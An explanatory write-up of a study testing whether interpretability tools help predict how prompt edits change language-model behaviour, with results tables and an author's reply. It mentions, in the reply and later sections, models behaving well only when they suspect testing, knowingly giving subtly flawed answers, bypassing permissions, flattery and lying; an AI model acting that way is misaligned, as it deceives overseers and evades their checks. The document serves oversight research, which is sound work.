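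Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not what the agent says about them, since many of the agent's explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The team labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought these edits worth testing.

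The team also removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose effect didn't recur when an agent redid the edit in its own way. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### No uplift over reading the transcript

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. They excluded steering and other interventions because these would have let Claude run something close to the experiment itself.

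The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The team repeated the test with two other predictors:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
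| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. When the team varied how often Opus could use each tool and how much of the transcript the autoencoders covered, the differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Having another model try to improve the prompts and settings overnight didn't help either. The team had helped develop two of the three tools, so they are unlikely to have been biased towards a negative result.

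The predictors used what the tools returned. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained this idea throughout the answer and never mentioned the surrounding code, and the predictor correctly concluded that the mistake would remain if that code were removed. In another case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because the name was a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong cause.

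Across all the claims, the tools mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. A judge checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found the cause explicitly stated for only three. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

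### Why tools that helped before did not help here

The earlier successes may have depended on traces of the planting. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is part of the prompt, so there is no such concept to find. The earlier successes were also uneven, as the AuditBench results showed.

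The tasks differ too. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover what is hidden, and a single word can be enough to reveal it. In CHIVE, the claim already names a possible cause and a behaviour, and the predictor has to decide whether the cause produces the behaviour. Pando supports this explanation, because its investigators also had to predict decisions and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them, even though the rules were planted rather than natural. Karvonen's team did not test the gradient methods that helped in Pando. Those methods are better suited to causal questions, but they are also similar to the excluded interventions.

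The tools may have failed to help partly because the natural behaviours were easy to predict from the text, but that can't be the whole explanation. Many of the behaviours were coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and the transcript alone gave fairly good predictions. On Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, the team kept only claims to which the transcript-only predictor had given a probability between 25% and 75%. The predictor's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still didn't help.

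The cause was not always obvious either. When asked to choose two shows from a list for a story, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, suggested that such habits may come from simple correlations in the training data. If so, a tool might have little processing to detect.

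### The authors' reply

Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, argues in the discussion of the post that the test's design favours behavioural methods. Its answers come from editing prompts, so each cause is something a person can see and change. He expects tools that read activations to be most useful where causes are hard to see or change. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this with prompts, researchers would need a realistic scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm, which is very hard to write. A model might also knowingly give an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

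This is a fair limit on the result, but it isn't evidence that the tools work in those cases. Marks thought they could plausibly have helped with CHIVE and became less confident in them when they didn't. The post also notes that statements about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction. For example, if a developer reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, readers will assume that the model wouldn't have bypassed them if it had regarded doing so as illegitimate. The post recommends treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

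Another defence is that tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause. They described each behaviour, without the cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but the results suggest that a tool's hypotheses should also be compared with guesses made without the tool.

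### What a correct prediction shows

A predictor can predict counterfactuals accurately without any information about the model's internal workings. Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. The models had apparently learned how such models tend to behave, and gained no advantage from access to their own internal states.

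The value of an explanation also depends on who uses it. When trained models explained their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which could already predict well from the transcript. A tester who used only weak predictors would have concluded that the explanations were good.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives some reason to think that activations contain useful information that current tools miss. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate observer role, partly with CHIVE-style experiments. On tests for problems such as flattery and lying, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a different model that only read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored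 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that the observer benefits from having the same weights as the model it observes. However, both larger models also did worse than the model that only read transcripts, so their training may have suited them badly. On the more natural examples of lying, the observer was about as good as the best alternative.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

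The study by Karvonen and colleagues differed from the auditing games in the origin of the behaviour, the question and often the model, so it can't show which difference removed the uplift. They did not score the tools on planted and natural versions of the same task.

A direct test would compare planted and natural cases while keeping the question and the model as similar as possible. Gemma already makes mistakes about randomNum when the parameters are called max and min. Testers could train copies of Gemma to make the same mistake with two names that don't normally cause it. They would use several training methods and adjust each until the mistake occurred in about 87% of answers, as it does naturally. They would make matching edits for both versions, such as renaming one parameter or adding a comment, and check that these have similar effects. The same predictor would judge the same kinds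 of claims, with and without each tool. To draw a general conclusion, the testers would have to repeat this with many behaviours.

The testers would need a second task, in which an investigator must name the unusual behaviour without being told what it is. This task is harder to score for natural behaviour than for planted behaviour, because an ordinary model has many odd habits and a correct guess may name one that nobody has recorded. The testers would have to check each guess with new experiments on the model.

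If the earlier successes came from traces left by planting, the tools should help identify planted behaviours but not natural ones. If the kind of question matters more, the tools should help identify both but fail to predict how edits affect either. If the natural behaviours were too easy, how much the tools help should depend on how well the answer can be predicted from the transcript alone, for planted and natural behaviours alike.
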